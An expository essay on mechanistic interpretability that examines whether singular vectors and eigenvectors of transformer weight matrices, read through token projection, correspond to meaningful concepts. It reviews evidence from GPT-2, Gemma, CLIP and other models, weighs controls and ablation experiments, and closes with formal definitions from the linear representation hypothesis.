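# Why the singular vectors and eigenvectors of language-model weights might track meaning

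## Weight matrices, their decompositions and the question

A language model such as GPT-2 multiplies lists of numbers, called activations, by large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. Training sets the entries of the matrices, which then stay fixed, while the model computes new activations for every piece of text. Standard methods in linear algebra break a matrix into simpler parts, each with its own direction in the space of activations. When researchers break up the weight matrices of language models in this way, some of the directions favour words with a common theme, such as animals or places. No accepted theory explains why this happens or when it should fail.

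The problem belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. Several groups in the field already rely on such directions to identify what a model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, reviewed that work and concluded that it still lacked a sound justification.

### The matrices of a transformer

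Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, also called lm_head, converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the next token from those scores.

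Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from one token to another. Each contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four matrices, called query, key, value and output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that these four are easier to understand as two products:

- The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, controls where the head looks. If x is the vector of the current token and y the vector of an earlier one, the number xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y scores how much the first token attends to the second.
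- The OV matrix, W_OW_V, controls what the head copies from a token once it attends to it, and in what form the copy arrives.

Both products are d by d matrices, but an attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so each matrix has at most that many independent directions.

The other kind of layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which handles each token separately. Its first matrix maps the residual-stream vector to a list that is typically four times as long, with one entry per neuron. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry by itself, and a second matrix maps the result back to d numbers. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a neuron's weights in the first matrix as a "reader" of the residual stream and its weights in the second as a "writer". The models studied in that paper, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, also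 have a third matrix that acts as a gate. Its output passes through the nonlinear function and then multiplies the first matrix's output neuron by neuron.

### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a direction v that M only stretches, shrinks or flips, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors make most sense when inputs and outputs share one space, as they do for an OV matrix. A large positive eigenvalue then means that the head copies what it reads along that direction, while a negative one means that it writes the opposite. Elhage and colleagues found heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mostly to the current token, and suggested that these heads may delete information from the residual stream.

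MLP matrices are not square, so they have no eigenvectors. The singular value decomposition (SVD) works for any matrix. It writes M as a sum of simple terms:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the direction v the input contains, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ, and outputs the direction u scaled by the result. The v's are called the right singular vectors and the u's the left singular vectors, and the vectors within each set are perpendicular to one another. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, so v₁ is the direction that M stretches most. Keeping only the first few terms gives the closest approximation to M possible with that many terms.

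The two decompositions agree only for some matrices, though researchers sometimes call singular vectors "eigenvectors" regardless. The matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) shows the difference. It sends (1, 0) to (2, 0), so (1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. It sends (1, −1) to itself, so (1, −1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. These two directions are 45 degrees apart. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MᵀM, which are 3 ± √5, so they are about 2.29 and 0.87. The top right singular vector is about (0.85, 0.53), which is neither of the eigenvectors. M both rotates and stretches it, giving 2.29 times the top left singular vector, which is about (0.97, 0.23).

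Eigenvectors are the directions that pass through a matrix without being turned, while singular vectors show which inputs have the largest effect and what that effect is.

A QK matrix outputs a score instead of writing to the residual stream, so its singular vectors play slightly different roles. The SVD splits the score into a sum of terms σᵢ(x·uᵢ)(vᵢ·y). A term is large when the attending token's vector x points along uᵢ and the attended token's vector y points along vᵢ. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole head in these terms. On this account, information passes between two tokens only if the tokens match a pair of QK singular vectors and also activate a right singular vector of the OV matrix, all with non-negligible singular values. The paper treats the singular vectors as features that an automatic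 labelling method can describe in words. It covers ten models, from BERT-Base to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

### From a direction to a list of words

A singular vector of a real model is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers. The usual way to label it is token projection, which multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary token and uses the highest-scoring tokens as the label.

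Suppose a model had only two dimensions, the matrix M above were one of its OV matrices, and its vocabulary had four tokens with the unembedding vectors "cat" (0.9, 0.3), "dog" (0.8, 0.4), "is" (−0.1, 0.2) and "Tuesday" (−0.5, 0.6). The top left singular vector, u₁ = (0.97, 0.23), then gives scores of 0.94 for "cat", 0.87 for "dog", −0.05 for "is" and −0.35 for "Tuesday". Someone reading the top of this list would probably label the direction "animals". The bottom of the list is worth reading too, because changing the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves M the same but puts "Tuesday" first.

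The procedure has a clear meaning for a left singular vector of an OV matrix or of an MLP's second matrix, since the layer adds these vectors to the residual stream. Directions the layer reads from the stream need a further argument, which *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) supplies. Every reading operation is a dot product between the residual stream and a weight vector. Inserting the embedding matrix and an inverse of it between the two leaves the result unchanged but turns the dot product into a comparison of two lists of token scores. Strictly, the weight vector's scores should be computed with the inverse. The paper uses the transposed embedding matrix instead, because people read only the top of the list, and under the exact inverse the top few tokens represent the whole vector poorly.

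All this assumes that a middle layer uses roughly the same directions for the same meanings as the final layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says that this assumption often holds for the residual stream but may be less accurate for components inside attention and MLP layers, and in models whose representations rotate substantially from layer to layer. A direction could therefore have a clear meaning even if the list it produces makes no sense.

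A direction can also look meaningful when the model doesn't use it. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so a direction that happens to align with the vector for one animal will often rank other animals highly too.

### Weights against activations

Interpretability researchers usually run a model on a large amount of text and study its activations. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists several problems with this tool. A dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth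 of the computing power. The results also depend on the text used to train the dictionary. Dictionaries trained on general text usually lack a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one.

Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises a more basic objection. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistics of the activation space, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. Someone who studies only activations will probably find the first kind and may mistake them for the second.

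Analysing the weights avoids some of these difficulties. They are the same for every input, so nobody has to choose a dataset, and decomposing them needs no training. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the SVD to the MLP matrices of the GPT-2 family and reports that this is orders of magnitude more efficient than methods that train an auxiliary network. In principle, one could also search the weights for knowledge or behaviour that no test prompt brings out.

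However, weights do not record which inputs occur. If every activation that reached the small matrix M lay along its second right singular vector, the first term of the decomposition would have no effect, despite its larger singular value. Inspecting a model without running it saves compute, but is of little use if the resulting labels are wrong. Anyone who does this needs a reason to believe that a direction labelled "animals" has something to do with how the model handles animals.

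Avrahamy and colleagues show one way to check whether directions found in the weights track meaning. Without running the model, they searched near the weight vectors of individual MLP neurons for directions that score very high on a few tokens and close to average on the rest. A language model then described each direction with the help of example texts, and wrote some new passages that fitted the description and some that did not. A direction passed if its neuron responded more strongly to the passages that fitted. The average pass rate was between 46 and 71 per cent, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33 to 49 per cent for directions from sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline.

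That is good evidence that weights alone contain usable information about behaviour, but weaker evidence for singular vectors. The search favoured directions with sharply peaked lists of tokens, whereas the SVD does not use the vocabulary.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Singular vectors track meaning" can be a modest statement or a very ambitious one.

The weakest form of the claim that singular vectors track meaning is that a person can name some of them. Token projection is enough to support this, and researchers who projected the leading singular vectors of GPT-2's later layers found themes in many of them. But a name reflects how a reader interprets a list of words, and doesn't show what the model does with the direction.

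A stronger version holds that singular vectors match features that the model itself uses. Franco and colleagues define a feature as a representation with a consistent geometry and meaning and some functional role in the model. A singular vector aligns with a feature when their cosine similarity is high, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction. Franco and colleagues find it surprising that a singular vector should align with any feature, and more surprising that several should do so at once. Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, so the features would have to be nearly perpendicular too.

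A direction may produce a themed list without matching any feature the model uses, and a feature the model uses may have no obvious name. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect.

The strongest version adds that training provably produces the match. This requires a theorem that derives the singular vectors from the data and the training objective. Franco and colleagues prove such a result for a simplified attention head that learns to respond to one pair of features, under stated conditions on how the features are arranged. Nobody has proved it for a complete language model.

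### Five premises

To extend the strongest version to a whole language model, one would have to establish five premises.

1. Concepts are directions in activation space, or subspaces of a few dimensions. This is roughly the linear representation hypothesis. Without it a singular vector has nothing of the right shape to match. Sharkey and colleagues separate a weak form, in which some concepts are linear, from a strong form, in which all of them are, and report that the strong form is false for some models.

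2. The decomposition picks out directions that the model fixes, and not ones that depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The seventeenth entry of an activation therefore has no special standing. Singular vectors pass this test, since they rotate together with everything else and keep the same token lists. Rotation is the easiest case, however. Uneven stretching of the coordinates is harder to deal with, and so are singular values that nearly coincide.

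3. Training writes the structure of the data into those directions. *Small Singular Values Matter* offers some support from pretrained transformers. It compares their singular values with those of random matrices and finds departures at both the large and the small end. In those places the singular vectors overlap considerably with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, which are the uncorrelated directions of variation in the activations. So the weights do reflect the data there. It does not follow that they reflect concepts, as a direction of large variation may mix several of them.

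4. The network computes with these directions. An SVD describes one matrix at a time, while a transformer puts nonlinear steps between its matrices. In an MLP the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and a singular vector usually spreads over many neurons, so a signal that enters along one direction need not leave along one. *Beyond Components* nevertheless argues that the singular directions of a single head or MLP carry independent computations. Its tests include indirect object identification, in which the model has to work out that "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Ann".

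5. All of this survives when there are more concepts than dimensions. A matrix that acts on d dimensions has at most d singular vectors on each side with non-zero singular values, and a head that works in 64 dimensions has at most 64. Under superposition, the hypothesis that models store extra features by letting their directions overlap, most features could not have a singular vector to themselves. Sharkey and colleagues give this limit as a key reason why interpretability researchers no longer regard the SVD and similar methods as the state of the art for decomposing activations. Whether it is as damaging for weights depends on how many features any one matrix has to handle.

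## What is found when language-model weights are decomposed

The current practice of reading themes off singular vectors dates from 2022, when two researchers decomposed the OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2. They worked mostly on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. They applied token projection to the singular vectors with the largest singular values and read the top tokens in each list.

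### Themes in GPT-2

Many of the lists from later layers had an obvious subject. In one head of layer 22, different vectors had lists of words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. A head in layer 19 dealt with law, and its vectors with lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. The researchers often found that a head covered a broad field and each of its vectors covered part of it. But another head in layer 22 had separate vectors for frost, rain, dogs and killing, with no subject in common, and a third gave punctuation patterns and lists with no visible theme.

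Some vectors had a theme at each end. The clearest example had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. The researchers suggested that a network can store two such subjects on one line with little interference, because texts rarely use both at once.

MLP matrices covered a wider mix of subjects than any single head, but their individual vectors were about as easy to name. Themes also continued further down the spectrum in the MLPs, past the fiftieth vector, and had mostly disappeared by the hundredth. An OV matrix in this model has only 64 singular vectors with non-zero singular values, and the later ones were often unreadable.

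The researchers judged about 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 vectors in later layers to be interpretable. To make this judgement more rigorous, they labelled the top 40 vectors from the first MLP matrix of every layer by hand, 960 in all, which took about six hours. A vector passed if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its listed tokens fitted one theme. Lists that mixed two clear themes failed, as did most doubtful cases.

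They then used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. A second prompt asked GPT-3 whether each proposed label was right, and they counted a direction only if both answers were favourable. The share that passed typically rose from 40 or 50 per cent in early layers to 80 or 90 per cent in later ones. This pattern appeared in all three models, so it is not specific to GPT-2 Medium.

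### Where the themes run out

The direction that a matrix stretches most is usually among the hardest to interpret. In GPT-2, the first singular vector tended to have the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. Brown and colleagues decomposed the weights of image-recognition networks and also found the top direction less interpretable than those below it. In one network, it responded to something like fur or hair, which many classes of image share. This is probably because the largest singular value corresponds to whatever most inputs have in common, which seldom distinguishes one concept from another.

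Readable directions were rarer in layers closer to the input, and at about layer 5 the researchers could name only a few. Those few often concerned form, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", numbers or fragments of words.

Unreadable word lists from early layers could mean that these layers don't work with nameable directions, or only that token projection translates them badly. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, a company preprint on Gemma-2-2B, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) added directions from the weights to the residual stream, measured how every token's score changed, and compared the ranking of those changes with the ranking that token projection predicts. For directions from the second MLP matrix, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the last layer. In early MLPs, then, the word lists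 were almost no help in predicting what a direction did to the output. Whether readable or not, a list from an early layer is therefore weak evidence about whether the direction has a meaning and what that meaning is.

QK matrices gave much poorer results than OV matrices. The researchers attributed this to QK matrices often matching tokens by position or repetition. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, whatever that token is. The directions that support such a match need not favour any group of words.

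The hand labels and the GPT-3 labels also differed in how interpretability changed with rank. In the hand labels, the share of interpretable directions was low for the first few vectors, rose, and then fell. In the GPT-3 labels, it stayed at 70 to 80 per cent throughout the first 30. The researchers called this a major inconsistency. They had no correct answers to check the labels against, and they sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own.

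The prompt may account for some of the disagreement. GPT-3 reported themes that weren't there when its examples contained too many themed lists, and rejected nearly every list when they contained too few. One example in the final prompt was a list of fifteen very common tokens, including a comma, a bracket, "the", "and" and "is", with "prepositions" as the correct answer. Only five of the fifteen are prepositions. A model that follows this example will find a theme in any list of frequent tokens, and the first singular vector usually produces such a list.

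### The unembedding matrices of newer models

The unembedding matrix W is the best place to look for themes because it maps directly to the vocabulary, so no assumption about middle layers is needed. It has one row per token. If v is a right singular vector of W, then Wv = σu, so the left singular vector u is the token projection of v, up to the scale factor σ.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied the SVD to this matrix in GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, Gemma-2-2B from Google and Qwen2.5-1.5B from Alibaba. For each of the 30 leading vectors he took the 20 highest-scoring tokens and computed a "vocabulary cluster score", which is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of their rows:

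VCS = 2/(k(k − 1)) · Σ cos(w_a, w_b), summed over all pairs a < b, with k = 20

The score is 1 if all 20 rows point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Mean score | Highest score | Tokens in the highest-scoring cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Punctuation and very common words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 | 0.39 | 0.88 | English words in old spelling |
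| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 0.25 | 0.64 | Korean characters |

Most of the tight clusters reflect how words are written rather than what they mean. Gemma's consist of words printed with the long s, a letter resembling an f that printers gave up around 1800. Miyashita infers that the training data included many digitised old books. Qwen's tightest clusters are in Korean script but have no common subject. In GPT-OSS, some vectors correspond entirely to words in capitals, to numerals or to fragments that begin with a hyphen.

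Some vectors also favour words that share a theme. One GPT-OSS vector favours programming terms such as "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors", and one Gemma vector favours adverbs of judgement such as "ironically", "needlessly" and "inevitably". But these two vectors score only 0.19 and 0.28. Miyashita acknowledges that the score cannot distinguish similar meaning from similar script or function, so someone still has to read the lists to tell which it is.

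Gemma's old spellings also show how a cluster of tokens can differ from a feature. Three of the model's six leading singular vectors produce nearly the same list of long-s words, although the vectors are perpendicular. If a single direction represented old spelling, its squared cosines with these three vectors would sum to at most 1, so the three cosines could not all exceed 0.58. A tight cluster of tokens can top the list for every direction it has a positive cosine with, including directions that point mostly elsewhere.

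These numbers call for caution because they come from a preprint by a single author at a company, and the preprint is inconsistent in places. The leading GPT-OSS vector scores 0.30 in the main text and 0.41 in the appendix, possibly because the appendix lists 15 tokens per vector. The text gives three Qwen vectors scores of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.62, although the supposed maximum is 0.64. A figure caption describes Gemma's singular values as a power law, which contradicts the text. More seriously, Miyashita gives no score for randomly chosen tokens. If all of Gemma's rows pointed in somewhat similar directions, every cluster in the model would score well, and the comparison between models would mean little.

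Miyashita suggests, only in general terms, that singular vectors form such groups because vocabulary that occurs often enough and in similar contexts leaves a geometric trace in the matrix. The groups survive later training in Gemma, whose scores differ by less than 0.003 between the base model and the version trained to follow instructions. Miyashita attributes this to the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far singular vectors can turn when a matrix changes by a small amount. The theorem would explain why the groups persist if the change is small compared with the gaps between singular values, but not how the original directions arose. The groups were less stable in Qwen, where several vectors switched from brackets to words in various languages. Miyashita leaves the connection between these vectors and the model's behaviour to future work.

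### How a list can look more meaningful than it is

Token projection can produce related words from a direction that has nothing to do with them. For a random direction in the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 Medium, the scores of the roughly 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve, assuming for simplicity that all token vectors have the same length. The top token lies about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a token needs about 3.35 to enter the top 20. A token unrelated to the top one has a 1 in 2,500 chance of entering the top 20. But if "dog" comes first, a token whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with that of "dog" has about a 7 per cent chance, and one with a cosine of 0.8, perhaps "dogs", has about a 45 per cent chance.

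Even random directions should give small groups of near-duplicates, but hardly ever a list in which three quarters of the words share a subject. This agrees with the one control in the GPT-2 work, in which the researchers replaced the trained matrices with random Gaussian ones and saw no themes.

That control rules out the idea that every direction produces a theme. It is still a weak baseline, because a trained matrix differs from a Gaussian one both in the particular directions of its singular vectors and in the part of the space where they lie. A layer that has learned to influence the output will write mainly where the token vectors differ from one another, and an arbitrary mixture of directions from that region may well produce themed lists too. A Gaussian direction spreads evenly over all dimensions, including many that hardly affect the vocabulary.

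A stronger control would rotate the leading singular vectors at random within the space they span, keeping the singular values unchanged. Labellers would then read word lists from the original and rotated vectors without knowing which was which. If they judged the rotated vectors meaningful as often as the originals, the meaning would belong to the subspace rather than to the individual directions found by the SVD. Where singular values are nearly equal, which of these rotations the SVD returns is close to arbitrary. Researchers have applied a rotation control to attention heads in work on sparse attention decomposition, but neither the GPT-2 researchers nor Miyashita used one for their word lists.

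Rotating directions that track meaning can produce either a mixed list of top-scoring tokens or a coherent one. Suppose a head writes in two dimensions, animal tokens have the unembedding vector (0.9, 0), place names have (0, 0.9), and all other tokens are near zero. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Along the first, animals and places both score 0.64, so the top of the list mixes them. Along the second, animals score 0.64 and places −0.64, so the top of the list contains only animals. A labeller would call this second direction "animals", although it is 45 degrees from the axis on which the animal tokens lie.

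Lenient labelling makes the problem worse. Miyashita describes one GPT-OSS vector as "attribute and category nouns" and cites "Colours", "Ages", "Batteries", "Bench" and "Arms". The list in his appendix also includes "Spill", "Favor" and the fragments "Frequ", "Perman" and "Stabil". A sceptic could say that these are just capitalised words. In both studies, the same people proposed the themes and decided whether the lists fit them, but different people should do these two tasks.

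Even an accurate theme may be weak evidence about the network, because latent semantic analysis, which takes the SVD of a plain table of word counts per document, also produces themed directions.

### A fuller label than the top of the list

In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues measured how much a list of top matches leaves out. They used a version of CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions close together in a shared space. CLIP is not a language model, but its image encoder is a transformer with the same kind of attention heads. They decomposed the OV matrices of the encoder's last four layers, which gave 4,096 pairs of directions (4 layers × 16 heads × 64 pairs per head), and labelled the directions the heads write.

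The method approximates each direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts from a large dictionary, rather than listing the nearest concepts. It starts with the best match, then repeatedly adds a concept that fits what is still unexplained, favouring concepts that resemble those already chosen. One direction came out as a sum of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases, another as winter clothing and bare trees, and a third as "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

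A language model rated how well the concepts in each set belonged together, and the researchers measured how closely their weighted sum matched the original direction. The plain list of nearest concepts was very coherent but matched the direction poorly, and adding more concepts hardly helped. Choosing concepts only for the quality of the match gave a closer match but disjointed sets. The researchers' own method fell between these two on both measures. Its sets were coherent partly because it selects for coherence. No method matched every direction well, even with 50 concepts.

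That comparison matters for all the word lists above, which are also lists of nearest matches and can look convincing while describing a small part of the vector. The unexplained part may not matter much, however. When Gentile and colleagues replaced the directions in the last layer with their reconstructions, accuracy on several image-classification tests barely changed.

### Changing the directions and watching the output

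A direction's label is more credible if changing the direction changes the behaviour the label names. Removing one singular direction from a matrix takes a single subtraction, M − σuvᵀ. The GPT-2 researchers removed the fire direction in layer 22 this way and gave the model a prompt that made "fire" a very likely next word. The probability of "fire" fell much further than when they removed other directions from the same head, and removing the ice direction raised it. But one such edit rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because other heads and layers performed similar functions.

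Gentile and colleagues obtained larger effects by editing many directions at once. In one of their tests, Waterbirds, a model classifies birds pictured against the wrong kind of background, which misleads models that rely on the scenery. They used a language model to pick out, from the labels of all 4,096 directions, those related to backgrounds or locations, and set their singular values to zero. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5 to 82.7 per cent, and accuracy on the group of images that the model classified least accurately rose from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered accuracy on that group to 45.1 per cent.

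This is the best evidence so far that labels on singular vectors can be accurate enough to be useful, because the directions to remove were chosen by their labels alone. An older method that removes whole heads, after studying their activations on many images, reached 68.0 per cent, so much of the gain comes from finding the right heads. Other edits had smaller effects. Amplifying directions relevant to a task improved accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points on three datasets. Suppressing directions related to violence, nudity and similar content barely changed how often an unsafe caption retrieved a safe image (29.3 per cent before, 29.5 after), while a model trained for that purpose reached 46.3 per cent. The method also needs some data, despite the claim that it needs none, because it uses an average over a large set of images to line up the directions with the text.

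The most detailed intervention on a language model is in *Beyond Components*, which used GPT-2 Small. The researchers gave every singular direction in every attention head and MLP a coefficient between 0 and 1. They trained these coefficients to turn off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. For most matrices, turning a direction off replaced its signal with the signal from an altered prompt that had a different correct answer. This replacement tests whether the direction carries information that matters for the task, and it avoids feeding later layers unnatural inputs.

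| Task | Directions turned off | Accuracy before and after | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the indirect object | 91.3% | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Completing a range with a larger number | 95.2% | not applicable | 0.33 |

Performance on the first two tasks held up well. The paper also describes the effect on the third as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with an exact-match score of 0.33. Directions chosen using the dials preserved behaviour much better than those with the largest singular values, so the size of a direction's singular value is a poor guide to how much the direction matters for a task.

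The researchers then looked at single directions within a head that earlier research had linked to copying names. The seventh direction gave names an average value of +3.5 and words for actions, such as "went" and "gave", an average of −4.4. The twenty-eighth responded to names in general, usually more strongly at their first mention. The first responded to whichever token opened the text, 20 to 25 times as strongly as to any other. The leading vectors in other studies also had little to do with meaning. In the pronoun task, changing the strength of a single "he" or "she" direction flipped the prediction every time.

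These results show that a few singular directions can support a task, but not that singular directions are better units than others, since the dials could act only on the singular vectors. Training the same dials on a rotated basis would test this. If the same job then took many more directions, that would be some evidence that the singular vectors are the model's own units. The link between singular directions and interpretable subroutines "lacks formal justification", according to the paper.

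*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* takes a similar view of the MLP layers. It calls the input direction of each term a detector and the output direction an effector. It estimates how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction, and uses these estimates to identify the dominant pathways in the GPT-2 models. A large contribution shows that a pair matters to the prediction, but not that the pair has a single meaning.

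### How much of a layer's output the vectors carry

A direction with a large singular value may still matter little in practice, so Manvi and Tajreen tested whether the leading directions account for the output of a layer of Gemma-2-2B on ordinary text. They used about 16,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles. For each direction, they computed the average share of the output's squared length that lay along it and subtracted the share along a random direction.

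Manvi and Tajreen propose cutting a matrix into blocks of columns, usually 512 wide, and applying the SVD to each block. Directions from the blocks scored far higher than those from the whole matrix. For the second MLP matrix in layer 12, the average was 0.122 for the blocks and 0.015 for the whole matrix. For the attention output matrix in layer 18, the averages were 0.383 and 0.102. They conclude that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly.

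A flaw in the comparison reverses much of this conclusion. The singular vectors of a whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares of the output cannot add up to more than 1. With the default settings, the method takes two directions from each of 18 blocks of the MLP matrix, or 36 in all, and eight from the attention matrix. The average share cannot exceed 1/36, or 0.028, for 36 perpendicular directions, or 0.125 for eight. Directions from separate blocks may overlap, and here they must overlap heavily, counting the same part of the output several times, because their shares add up to about 4.4 (36 times 0.122).

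Multiplying the averages for the whole matrix by the number of directions makes the ordinary SVD look better. Its eight leading vectors account for about 82 per cent of the attention matrix's output in layer 18, and its 36 leading vectors account for about 54 per cent of the MLP matrix's output in layer 12. These are large shares for so few vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions. They support using singular vectors to summarise a layer's output, but the vectors could do this well without corresponding to concepts.

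The preprint also reports that all 182 matrices it tested, seven in each of 26 layers, passed its criteria, but the criteria were lenient. A correlation of 0.05 between the predicted and actual effects was enough, and the first six layers were exempt even from that. The software also tried several block sizes and kept the best passing result. The preprint states that "Energy lift is not human meaning", and none of its tests involved reading a label.

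### The spectrum of pure noise

Random-matrix theory offers a way to find learned structure without any labels. Before training, a weight matrix consists of independent random numbers, and the singular values of such a matrix follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the matrix is m by n, with m no larger than n, and its entries have mean zero and standard deviation s, then for large matrices nearly all singular values lie between

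s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m).

An MLP matrix in the smaller BERT model is 768 by 3,072. With a typical starting value of s = 0.02, the range for a matrix of that size is 0.55 to 1.66. Singular values outside the range are a sign that training has changed the matrix in a way that noise would not. For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero, so singular values can fall outside the range only by exceeding the upper limit.

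*Small Singular Values Matter* applied this test to BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Query matrices had many singular values above the range in all three models. Attention output matrices stayed close to the random curve. Pythia's MLPs had singular values both above and below the range. In Llama, two of the three MLP matrices had unusually small singular values, as did the key and value matrices, which are not square.

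Singular vectors overlapped most with the main directions of variation in a layer's inputs at the two ends of the singular-value spectrum. In a BERT layer, the best cosine between a right singular vector and one of these directions exceeded 0.5 at both ends and dropped sharply in between. A random vector in 768 dimensions would reach only about 0.12. In Pythia, the match for the largest singular values appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, while the match for the smallest came much later.

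A matrix can have a random-looking spectrum without being random. Rotating the singular vectors leaves every singular value unchanged, so a matrix could have meaningful vectors and still follow the curve for random matrices exactly. This may be why the attention output matrices look untrained in these models, while OV matrices in GPT-2, which include them, write in themed directions. The comparison with the data covered only the directions a matrix reads, but the themes appear in the directions it writes.

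Some of the directions that training has shaped most clearly have small singular values, and nobody has managed to name them. In BERT and Pythia, removing groups of singular values did the most damage when the values lay outside the range expected of a random matrix, and removing the smallest ones was especially harmful after the models had been fine-tuned for a task. But people who read word lists start from the largest singular values, and in GPT-2 they found few themes beyond the hundredth vector.

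## What a concept is in a formal statement

A theorem about meaning needs a mathematical object to represent a concept such as "animals", not just a label for a list of words. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the first of the five premises, that object is a direction in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025 and found that their definitions did not always agree. They argue that testing the hypothesis requires first specifying a model, a layer, a feature and a set of texts.

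One example is a small GPT model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the board from the model's activations with linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Probes for black and white stones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent. The model did represent the board linearly, but as "mine" and "yours" rather than as black and white, the description a person would probably try first. A successful probe, like a themed word list, doesn't show that the model uses the information. Lee and colleagues treat that as a separate claim.

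The three common candidates for a concept are a displacement, such as the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king"; the weights of a probe that measures the concept; and a steering vector that changes the concept when added to an activation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that displacements and probes are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. If a matrix A stretches the activation space, a displacement v becomes Av, while a probe w has to become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. The cosine between a displacement and a probe therefore depends on a choice of geometry that the linear representation hypothesis doesn't supply.

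### Concepts as pairs of words

The most widely cited formal definition comes from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which defines a concept as anything that one can change while leaving everything else alone. The definition is set in the last step of a language model, where a context x has a final activation λ(x), each word y has an unembedding vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

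1. A concept is a variable with two values, such as male⇒female. Pairs of words that differ only in that value specify it: ("man", "woman"), ("king", "queen") and so on.
2. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English⇒French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not.
3. The concept has a direction g in unembedding space if, for every pair, the second word's vector minus the first word's vector is a positive multiple of g.
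4. It has a direction l in activation space if the same is true of pairs of contexts. The two contexts in a pair, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", must differ in how likely they make the concept and agree on every concept separable from it.

The direction g is used to measure the concept. Under the softmax formula, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is a positive multiple of λ·g. The multiple may differ between word pairs, but g is the same for all of them.

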